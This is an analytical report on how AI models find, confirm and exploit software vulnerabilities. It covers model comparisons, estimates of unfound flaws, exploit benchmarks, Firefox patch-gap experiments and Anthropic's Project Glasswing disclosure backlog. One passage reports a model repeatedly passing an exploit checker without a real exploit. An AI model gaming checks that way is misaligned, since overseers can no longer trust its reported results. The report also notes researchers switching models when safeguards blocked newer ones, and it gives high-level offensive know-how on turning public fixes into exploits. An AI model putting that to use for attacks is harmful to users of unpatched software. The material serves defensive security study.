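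Echo has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a service that runs several models over the same code. But all three models did get the same version of the code, harness and checks. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models first produced 446 findings. Echo then filtered out repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that an attacker could not reach. All three models had flagged eight of the original findings, and the filter removed seven of them, so agreement between models was poor evidence that a flaw was real, as in Snyk's tests.

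A model can miss a flaw even if it is capable of recognising it. In one case, a 512-byte input could crash any service that used the JavaScript library to add files to an archive. The library treats this kind of bad input as a warning almost everywhere, but in one place the error bypasses the application's error handling and stops the whole program. Mythos found the flaw, but GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed it. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith (2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*) that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack. Either model might have found the flaw on another run.

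Echo ran each model only once per project. Mythos cost about $303, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and GLM-5.3 $22, so a defender could have run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times for the price of one Mythos run. Mythos had the most findings that passed Echo's checks, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one of the three projects, and GLM-5.3 found confirmed issues that the other two missed.

Many of the 121 issues may not be real. The models had rated 55 of them high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. It confirmed 31 as high. For another 11, the exploits worked but did much less damage than the model had claimed, and for the remaining 13 the exploits failed. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, although Echo had found it the least reliable of the three models at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 may therefore be real flaws that GLM-5.3 failed to trigger. Echo did not run this test on the other 66 issues,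 which the models had rated lower.

### Estimating the flaws that neither search found

An older experiment produced two lists of flaws that were shorter but better checked. Wang and colleagues built CyberGym mainly to test whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws from a description. They also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects for new flaws. A finding counted only if the model produced an input that crashed the program, and the researchers then checked the cause by hand. GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both models found.

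If a defender had fixed the seven flaws GPT-4.1 found, an attacker with GPT-5 would still have had 18. If the defender had used GPT-5 and the attacker GPT-4.1, the attacker would have had three. We can get these counts from the lists without knowing how many flaws the projects contained.

To estimate how many flaws neither model found, we can use Geer's frog-counting method, which statisticians call capture–recapture. GPT-5 found four of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 had found, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws within the models' reach, its 22 finds are 57% of the total, which gives

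7 × 22 / 4 = 38.5

The two models found 25 distinct flaws out of an estimated total of about 38, so about 13 would remain. The estimate is very rough because it depends on the number of flaws both models found, which was only four. One more shared flaw would have lowered the estimated total to 31, and one fewer would have raised it to 51.

It also assumes that the second model is no more likely to find a flaw if the first model found it. For example, two searchers might each find an average of 45 of a program's 100 flaws, with a 0.8 probability of finding each flaw in one half and a 0.1 probability for each flaw in the other half. In the second row of the table, the same half is easy for both searchers. In the third row, the flaws that are easy for one are hard for the other.

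| How the two searches are related | Flaws both find | Estimated total | Flaws only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all flaws equally hard | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| The same flaws are easy for both | 32.5 | 62 | 12.5 |
| Each is good where the other is bad | 8 | 253 | 37 |

Capture–recapture underestimates the total number of flaws when some are easy for every searcher to find, because the results overlap more, and overestimates it when searchers specialise in different kinds of flaw, because the results overlap less. Fuzzilli and Big Sleep partly specialise in this way, so the method could overestimate how many flaws remain in V8. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came from one company and ran in the same harness, so the same kinds of flaw were probably easy for both, and the estimate of 38 is more likely to be too low than too high.

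Another CyberGym result suggests that this estimate is much too low. When GPT-4.1 searched old versions of programs without a description of the known flaw, it triggered that flaw only 3.5% of the time. If it had the same chance of finding each new flaw, the seven it found imply a total of about 200. The true number could be higher, because OSS-Fuzz had found the known flaws but missed the new ones, so the new ones are probably harder to find. It could also be lower, because many projects contain more than one program to test, which may have given GPT-4.1 several chances at some of the new flaws.

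With 200 flaws and independent errors, the two models would have found fewer than one flaw in common on average. They found four, so even this small overlap may show that they tend to find the same flaws.

### Why benchmarks show more overlap

In CyberGym's live search, the older model found only 18% of the flaws that the newer model found. In the benchmark of flawed code changes, GPT-5.6 sol found 71% of the flaws that GPT-6 sol found. Both comparisons pair successive models from the same company, so the 18% figure can't simply be due to different companies' models missing different flaws.

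Much of the difference comes from what share of the flaws in the code each search finds, which is its recall. If two searches make independent errors and all flaws are equally hard to find, the second will find the same share of the first's finds as it does of all flaws. Two such searches will share 75% of their finds if each has 75% recall, but only 5% if each has 5% recall. To tell whether two models miss the same flaws, we have to compare their overlap with the overlap their recall alone would produce.

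These figures are easy to misread, as CyberGym's main test shows. The best of eleven models reproduced 17.9% of the known flaws, and all eleven together reproduced 27.2%. The models were succeeding on many of the same tasks. If their errors had been independent and the tasks equally hard, just five of the eleven would together have reproduced about 41%. Wang and colleagues, however, took the results as a sign of low overlap.

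The same check makes Echo's headline result less surprising. If its three libraries contained 300 issues and each model independently found 16% of them, we would expect about 102 issues to be found by only one model, 19 by two and one by all three. That is almost exactly what Echo reported. The models could have missed different issues simply because each one missed most of them.

False alarms make the overlap look even lower, because different models can raise different ones. Among the severe findings Echo tested, 13 in 55 were false. At that rate, about 29 of all 121 findings would be false. If each of those had been reported by only one model, removing them would lower the estimated stock of flaws from about 300 to about 190. The benchmark, by contrast, counted only correct explanations of known flaws.

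Two models' results can also differ because each model was run only once. The internet company Cloudflare found that one run of an early version of its AI bug-hunting tool caught only about half the bugs that several runs did, mostly the simpler ones. Two models run once each will therefore produce different lists, even if they are equally good at finding every flaw. Echo would have needed to run each model at least twice to tell differences between models from differences between runs. SRLabs found that a small Qwen model on a laptop reported about as many issues in two applications as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did, including some that only it reported. When each run catches only a fraction of the bugs, even a clearly weaker model should find some that the others miss.

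Benchmarks contain only flaws that somebody has already found, and the models in SecPRBench were told which change to examine. Both facts raise recall, which increases the overlap between what different tools find. The live hunts, by contrast, include obscure code and flaws that even the best current tools can barely find.

### What happens when the defender keeps searching

Running the same models repeatedly would uncover more flaws and increase the overlap between their finds. If each of Echo's models had a 16% chance of finding any given issue on each run, ten runs of one model would find about 83% of the issues. If a second model also ran ten times, it would find about 83% of what the first found. A defender who scanned once would leave most of the flaws for any attacker to find, even one with a weaker model. Ten scans would leave about a sixth. In practice, progress would be slower because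 some flaws are harder to find than others.

The benchmark is a better guide than Echo's study for a defender who scans exhaustively, checks every report and fixes the real flaws. After many passes, chance and neglected files matter less, and the remaining flaws are mostly ones the defender's models cannot recognise. Attackers with similar or weaker models should then find little, and finding most of the surviving flaws should take a stronger model. The live hunts are a better guide for a defender who has run one or two scans over a large program and assumes the job is done.

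It is hard to know whether a scan has found every bug. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes AI bug hunts in radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs. The developer pancake maintains radare2, which has over a million lines of code. Pancake had early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams, and fixed all the bugs it found early in the year. In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects, and about two weeks later its scanner sent pancake 372 reports. Each included steps to reproduce the flaw, and pancake spotted no false alarms among them.

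We can't tell how many of the 372 flaws missed by the first search were found because Mythos was stronger. Pancake gives a lot of credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds the program with AddressSanitizer and runs it to check each finding. The first search may also have covered only part of the code, and some of the flaws may have been added since.

A defender in pancake's position could run the second scanner on the code as it was before the first round of fixes and check how many of its confirmed finds were already on the first list. That share estimates how many of the flaws the second scanner can find were also found by the first search. In CyberGym, it was 4 out of 22. If the share is that low, the defender should run more passes before worrying much about a rival's slightly better model. If it is close to 100%, few of the flaws that the second scanner can find are left, though a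 stronger model may still find others.

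## From a known flaw to a working exploit

An attacker who finds a flaw that the defender missed still has to build an exploit for it. This is a separate skill, and AI models acquired it suddenly. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly do it. By November, an OpenAI model had built exploits for hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel.

### The stages of an exploit

First, the attacker has to find an input that makes the program run the faulty code under the conditions where it fails. Often this only crashes the program. To go further, the attacker has to turn the crash into control, for example over what the program writes to memory and where. Mitigations make this harder. Many systems load their code and data at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what is stored at a given address. The exploit also has to work reliably, because each failed attempt may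 crash the target and alert its owner.

Several details affected how hard it was to exploit the flaw in FreeBSD's file server. The faulty code runs only for requests that the server already recognises, so Mythos Preview had to find a way past that check. Its attack was too long for the available space, so it spread the attack over six requests. But two protections that usually stop this kind of attack were missing. FreeBSD doesn't randomise the kernel's addresses, and the compiler had not added the usual check for overwritten memory to the faulty code.

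Linux was harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that let an attacker write outside the proper memory, many of them triggerable over a network. After several thousand scans, the model had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did succeed at local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run programs on a computer takes full control of it. In nearly a dozen cases, the model did this by combining two to four flaws.

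Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken mitigations that work mainly by making an attack tedious, since a model can carry out tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, such as randomized memory addresses, to remain useful.

### The same Firefox flaws, two models

Anthropic measured the sharpest difference between two models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 received the flaws with inputs that triggered them, a virtual machine and a program that checked its results. It had about 350 attempts, with varied hints about which code to look at. An exploit counted if it read a secret file on the checker's system and copied the contents into a new file, which the engine is designed to prevent. The researchers had to tighten the checker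 several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

The target was easier to exploit than a real browser. It was a stripped-down version of the engine running without the rest of Firefox, so it had no sandbox. The researchers had also removed some other security features of modern browsers. An attacker would have needed further exploits to do real harm.

Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in about 350 attempts. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, never built one. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model built a working exploit 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. If it also had about 350 attempts, the success rate rose from 0.6% to 52%.

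Those 181 successes can't each have used a different flaw, because the models had only dozens of bugs to work with. Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that the flaw in the exploit they analysed was unusually easy to exploit, since it needed no elaborate arrangement of memory and no second flaw. If most of Mythos Preview's successes came from a few easy flaws, the test mainly shows that the model had become reliable at exploiting them, and is weaker evidence about how many of a browser's flaws it can exploit.

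Another Anthropic test covered both finding flaws and exploiting them. Each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next.

| Worst crash caused | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250–275 | 595 |
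| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but only Mythos Preview took full control of any target. One reason is that an exploit requires success at every stage. A model that is twice as likely to succeed at each of four stages will complete 16 times as many exploits. A modest lead in general ability can therefore produce a small lead in finding flaws and a very large one in exploiting them.

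### Three benchmarks of known flaws

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could trigger flaws, without asking for exploits. They collected 344 flaws from V8, SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. They told each model which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error to expect. The model then had 90 minutes to write an input that triggered the flaw, and could not use a fuzzer.

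| Model | V8 (103 flaws) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux (137) | Total (344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 (58%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 (31%) |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 (4%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

The three open-weight models at the bottom did far worse than open-weight models do at reviewing code, where a later version of GLM matched the leaders. A model can explain a flaw after reading the code, but to trigger one in a browser it has to get the engine's compiler into a particular internal state. The closed models may have done better on Linux because the kernel takes requests in a fixed, documented form.

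Some of the gap between the closed models comes from the 90-minute time limit, which Opus 4.6 reached on 208 of the 344 flaws. On Linux, it solved 91% of the tasks it finished, compared with 83% for GPT-5.5, although the tasks it finished were probably the easier ones. Attackers have no such limit, so the gap would be smaller for a patient attacker. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because safeguards blocked newer Claude models from this kind of work on the service they used.

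Opus 4.6, the weaker model, triggered nine flaws in SpiderMonkey that GPT-5.5 did not, but only two in V8.

ExploitGym and ExploitBench test the later stages. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. A model receives a description of each flaw and must exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing, with the standard mitigations switched off. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that this is probably possible for only 60–70% of the flaws, so even a perfect model would score about 65%.

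The ExploitGym results described earlier imply that Mythos Preview exploited at least 147 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 at least 117. Bot Mutiny relays the scores OpenAI has since reported for GPT-6 Cyber and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

| Model | Share of all 898 flaws | Share of those probably exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | At least 13% | At least 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16% | At least 25% |
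| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | 75% |

OpenAI ran two of the tests itself and may have given its models more time or better tools. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Cyber is therefore less certain than the difference between the two Cyber models.

ExploitBench is smaller but more realistic. It has 41 V8 flaws that are known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code, and it leaves the standard mitigations on. A model earns points for each of 16 capabilities it gains, such as reading any part of memory, and full marks if it runs its own code, so the scores can distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that only causes a crash.

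### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

On 4 November, the day before it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI described a much larger test on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline that searches for flaws, confirms them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. In one run, the system reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the system used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

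All 948 exploits are local privilege escalations, so an attacker first needs another way to run programs on the machine. The result doesn't show that AI can now exploit the Linux kernel over a network, which Mythos Preview failed to do in April.

In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced about four months earlier, exploited only 166 flaws. The difference is nearly sixfold, but not all of it comes from better exploit building. The pipeline starts by searching for flaws, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have had fewer to exploit. It was also a general model without GPT-6 Cyber's security tuning, which can matter. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026) reports that in a test of finding flaws in web applications without their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and the untuned GPT-6 Astra found 32.0%. On ExploitGym, where both OpenAI models were tuned and were given the flaws, the newer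 one did only 1.5 times as well.

An attacker targeting an unpatched kernel would gain little from this lead, because one working exploit is enough and both models had more than a hundred. The lead starts to matter once defenders have fixed most of the flaws that the older model could exploit.

### Whether Mythos Preview was a jump

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cybersecurity tests. In June, Epoch AI compared the two models using its index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of one to five months, and that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead. The ranges overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

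Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some groups had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Much of the jump came from harder tests, including ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's simulated networks. On one of those networks, the April version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

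The evidence for a jump in finding flaws was weaker. Epoch AI cites curl, whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they received Mythos Preview's results. The new model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues any better than the earlier tools. Optimists about a small lead hope for this outcome, which is the opposite of what happened with Firefox. But curl is far smaller than a browser. A low yield from one scan also doesn't show that curl was free of flaws, since HoF-Bench's small models later missed several older curl flaws that AISLE's system had found.

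Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Both may come from its skill at exploitation, because a model that can build exploits can check suspected flaws by trying to exploit them.

### What the lead is worth against unfixed flaws

We can add exploitation to the surviving-flaws formula. Let eᵢ be the probability that the attacker can exploit flaw i after finding it. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is then

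Σ aᵢeᵢ(1 − dᵢ)

The formula doesn't include the defender's skill at building exploits. A defender that fixes every flaw it finds loses nothing by being very bad at exploiting them.

Mozilla fixed the Firefox 147 flaws in February, for example, although Opus 4.6 could exploit almost none of them. By the time Mythos Preview could exploit them repeatedly, anyone who had updated Firefox was protected. If Mozilla had fixed only the flaws that Opus 4.6 proved exploitable, it would have fixed at most two.

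For flaws that the defender missed, however, being better at exploiting flaws can matter much more than being better at finding them. In the earlier example of 100 flaws with independent errors, an attacker as good as the defender at finding flaws found 16 that the defender had missed, and one with five points more recall found 17. If the first attacker can exploit 10% of its 16, roughly GPT-5.6 Sol's share if it had tried all 1,724 Linux flaws, it has 1.6 usable flaws. GPT-6 Cyber's share of 55% would give it 8.8, and five more points of recall would add only about 0.6 to that.

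Raising the usable share of flaws from 10% to 55% has an even larger effect on chains. In the earlier three-layer example, it lifts the chance of a full chain from 8% to 87% with 17 surviving flaws, and from 0.4% to 22% with only 5. These figures are probably too high for a browser, since 55% is the rate for local attacks on the Linux kernel, and a sandbox may be harder to escape. Still, a defender who relied on most leftover flaws being unusable would lose much of that protection when a better exploit builder appeared.

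### When defenders fix only what they can exploit

Few defenders can fix everything at once, so a team with thousands of reports has to rank them. A working exploit is the most convincing reason to put a flaw at the top, but a weaker model may fail to build one only because it lacks the ability.

OpenAI's Linux figures show how serious this mistake could be. The table assumes that a defender knows of all 1,724 flaws and that the 166 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited are among the 948 that GPT-6 Cyber exploited. It shows how many of the 948 would remain for an attacker with GPT-6 Cyber.

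| What the defender fixes | Exploitable flaws left |
|---|---|
| All 1,724 | 0 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | About 398 |
| The 166 that the older model exploited, then 834 others at random | About 363 |
| Only the 166 that the older model exploited | 782 |
| The 948 that the newer model exploited, then 52 others | 0 |

If a defender has enough staff to fix 1,000 flaws, ranking them by the older model's exploits is barely better than choosing at random. Ranking them by the newer model's exploits lets the defender fix every flaw that this attacker could use. A defender with the older model would do better to rank flaws by other criteria, such as the type of memory error and whether an outsider can reach the code. Mozilla similarly rates flaws mostly from the type of crash.

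Judging a flaw by its type can also be misleading. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the FreeBSD overflow, because FreeBSD normally has a protection against that kind of attack. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the protection was missing there. In another case, a fuzzer reported a Linux flaw as an improper memory read, because the tool flags only the first improper access. The same code then writes to memory improperly, which is much more dangerous. Mythos Preview later turned that flaw into an exploit.

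Some flaws that are harmless alone become dangerous when combined. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. This helped the companies decide which minor bugs to fix. A defender whose model can't build such chains has no obvious reason to fix any of the individual bugs quickly.

Expert review won't catch every mistaken severity rating. The contractors who checked Mythos Preview's ratings were within one level of the model in 98% of 198 cases, which suggests that it judges reports much as experts do. But an expert who reads the FreeBSD report without trying an exploit could make the same mistake as the model. The 30 underrated Firefox issues that GPT-6 Cyber exposed suggest that such mistakes occur even in a well-staffed project.

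### How quickly other models caught up

Mythos Preview's lead in exploitation lasted only months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber had about doubled Mythos Preview's ExploitGym result before November, if the two models' scores can be compared. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at building exploits, although it completed 36.7% of the tasks in a test of whole attacks, compared with Mythos Preview's 29.2%.

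Open-weight models took a little longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro became free to download in early November, about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. It roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but those networks had planted vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos Preview at exploiting a browser or a kernel.

By then OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as Critical for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber. Initially, OpenAI gave it only to approved customers, who could use it to decide which flaws to fix first. Everyone else had to decide with a weaker model, and couldn't be sure that a flaw it failed to exploit was safe to leave for later.

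## Flaws found but not yet fixed

An attacker can sometimes exploit a flaw that the defender has already found. Firefox's source code is public, and Mozilla often adds a security fix to it days or weeks before users receive a version that includes the fix. During this patch gap, anyone can read the fix, work out what flaw it repairs and attack the version that people still use. The fix also shows where the flaw is, so the attacker can skip localisation, the step at which many models failed in the FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests.

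### Six Firefox releases, six working attacks

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on this gap. The researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. For each Firefox release, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on release day. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers first prompted the model to look for fixes that were not yet in the stable version. The model then worked without help and chose which flaws to use.

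The goal was to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, even if the visitor clicks on nothing. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per release.

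GLM-5.3 had no lead over the defenders, since Mozilla was using stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But against the most recent releases, published fixes were not enough. The model also needed an unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered by itself in every attempt and which Mozilla had not fixed despite months of scanning. This fits the earlier evidence that a weaker model can find flaws that stronger ones have missed. Several of the six successes relied on this same flaw, so the six are not independent.

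Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The fix should make similar attacks harder, but Epoch AI has not established whether they still work.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. It spent about as much on Chrome without a comparable success, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They described the task to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and none of the companies that provided the model blocked any of the work.

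A stronger model still helps an attacker who starts from a fix. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the underlying flaws and built working exploits for eight, while Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited two. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, the engine ran by itself, without the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour. After making that fix, Mozilla had taken 18 days to release the version containing it.

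### Where Project Glasswing's findings got stuck

A flaw can also stay open because nobody has written a fix. Alongside its partners' work in Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the scans had found 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 that the model rated high or critical.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws |
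|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

For each flaw, a security firm or Anthropic first reproduces it and reassesses its severity. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers, who have to understand it, then design, test and release a patch. Users then have to install the patch. At some maintainers' request, Anthropic sent 1,129 reports of all severities without these checks. About 175 of the 530 disclosures in the table were made this way.

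Most of the backlog had therefore not yet reached the maintainers. People had yet to check about 4,450 of the 6,202 reports, and Anthropic still had 827 confirmed flaws to disclose. But faster disclosure would not have solved the problem, because some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches.

Anthropic says that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This is hard to reconcile with 455 of the 530 reported flaws still being open, unless most reports were very recent or the average covers only patched flaws and so leaves out the slow cases.

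In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the small number of patches "weird" and suspected something was wrong with the data. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but it could publish how long reports have been waiting, or how many each project has rejected, without helping attackers much.

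In May, Anthropic offered three explanations for why so few flaws had been fixed. Maintainers were early in the 90 days they customarily get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overloaded. The first explanation no longer holds, because the 90 days have passed for flaws reported by May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 26,153 possible flaws and 202 recorded fixes in Anthropic's public ledger as of early September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the latest figures, 37,966 possible flaws and 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in two months, but only 15 fixes. Even if all 217 fixes were for the 1,129 unvetted reports sent by May, over 80% of those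 reports would still be open.

But the ledger probably misses many fixes. Anthropic did not update it between May and September. VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes, though some may concern software outside the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects. Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fix flaws in their own products without reporting them there, so 217 out of 37,966 is not Glasswing's overall repair rate.

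Some reports don't need a security fix. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities, but someone still had to read all 34.

### What a head start is worth

Say that defenders get a model H months before attackers do, and that they fix a fraction f of the known flaws that remain each month. When attackers get the model, the share of those flaws still open is

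(1 − f)^H

Selected defenders got Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that similarly capable models had arrived, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. H was therefore about five months, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models. After five months, 59% of the known flaws are still open if defenders fix 10% of the remaining ones each month, and 3% are still open if they fix half.

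The fixes recorded in the ledger give a far lower rate. In early September, maintainers had about 2,100 disclosed flaws still open, and the ledger gained 15 fixes in the next two months. That is about 0.4% a month, which would leave 98% open after five months. The true rate is surely higher, but it would have to be many times higher for maintainers to fix most of the flaws during a five-month head start.

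We can use the earlier example of 100 flaws to compare the value of more time with that of a better model. The defender finds 80 flaws, and the attacker later finds the same 80 plus five more. The defender has a five-month head start and could improve its position with either a sixth month or the attacker's better model from the beginning. With the better model, it would learn of all 85 flaws.

| Known flaws fixed each month | Of the 80, still open after five months | Extra flaws fixed with a sixth month | Extra flaws fixed with the better model |
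|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 47 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 19 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

The extra month is worth more than the better model if the defender fixes less than about 30% of the known flaws each month. A slow defender can't finish its list of flaws, and the better model mostly makes the list longer. A faster defender has few known flaws left after five months, so it gains more from learning about the five that the better model adds. An attacker whose model is as good as the defender's does very well against a slow defender. If the defender fixes 10% a month, the attacker has 47 flaws to use, and five points of extra recall would add only five.

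Hiring more people can help more than either option. Raising the share of known flaws fixed each month from 10% to 20% leaves 26 open after five months instead of 47.

The formula is too favorable for projects with a fixed number of volunteers. It assumes that doubling the number of known flaws doubles the number fixed each month, but a team that can repair eight flaws a month can't repair more because its list has grown from 80 entries to 800. On the other hand, the example assumes that the attacker finds everything the defender found. Findings in live bug hunts overlapped much less, so an attacker who scans only once or twice would find fewer of the unfixed flaws.

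Josh Aas of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group guesses in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. He expects the great majority of other projects to be extremely vulnerable, because they lack the staff, the money for AI scans or a quick way to get updates to their users.

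### Releasing faster

Mozilla used to ship a major Firefox release every four weeks, with one scheduled update in between. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced weekly updates in May, and Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) explains the move to major releases every two weeks from September. The median gap was 19 days for the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, which Mozilla shipped in February and March, before these changes.

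Suppose an exploit takes two days to build, fixes become public at random times, and each fix goes into the next release. With a release every four weeks, the attacker can use the exploit for about 12 days on average before the fix ships. Weekly releases cut this to under two days, even if they don't stop the attack.

Real fixes often take longer than this to reach users. Mozilla's engineers need several days to test a browser before release, and Antipov (2026) notes in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that users don't always install updates at once. All six releases in Epoch AI's experiment came after Mozilla had sped up its schedule, and they were current for an average of just under a week each. An attacker who started on release day and took the full 48 hours would still have had more than four days left.

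More scanning also gives attackers more fixes to study, and they can pick the easiest and ignore the rest. Mozilla has shipped over seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts over 200 in the Firefox and Chrome updates of one week in October.

### Hiding the fixes

Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, and Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that it keeps the bug reports private until most users have updated. Mozilla has also resumed withholding regression tests until the fix ships. These tests check that a repaired bug has not returned, but they can also show an attacker how to trigger the flaw.

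These measures probably slow attackers down, but good evidence suggests they are not enough. GLM-5.3 recognised security fixes despite the bland descriptions. Mythos Preview still triggered 14 of the 18 flaws after Xiao and colleagues removed the regression tests and withheld the private reports. People may already be watching public code for fixes. KIberblick reports that in August someone scanned a proposed security fix ten minutes after a maintainer of the programming language OCaml posted it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) presents Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that such clues now undermine embargoes, which duplicate reports had already weakened.

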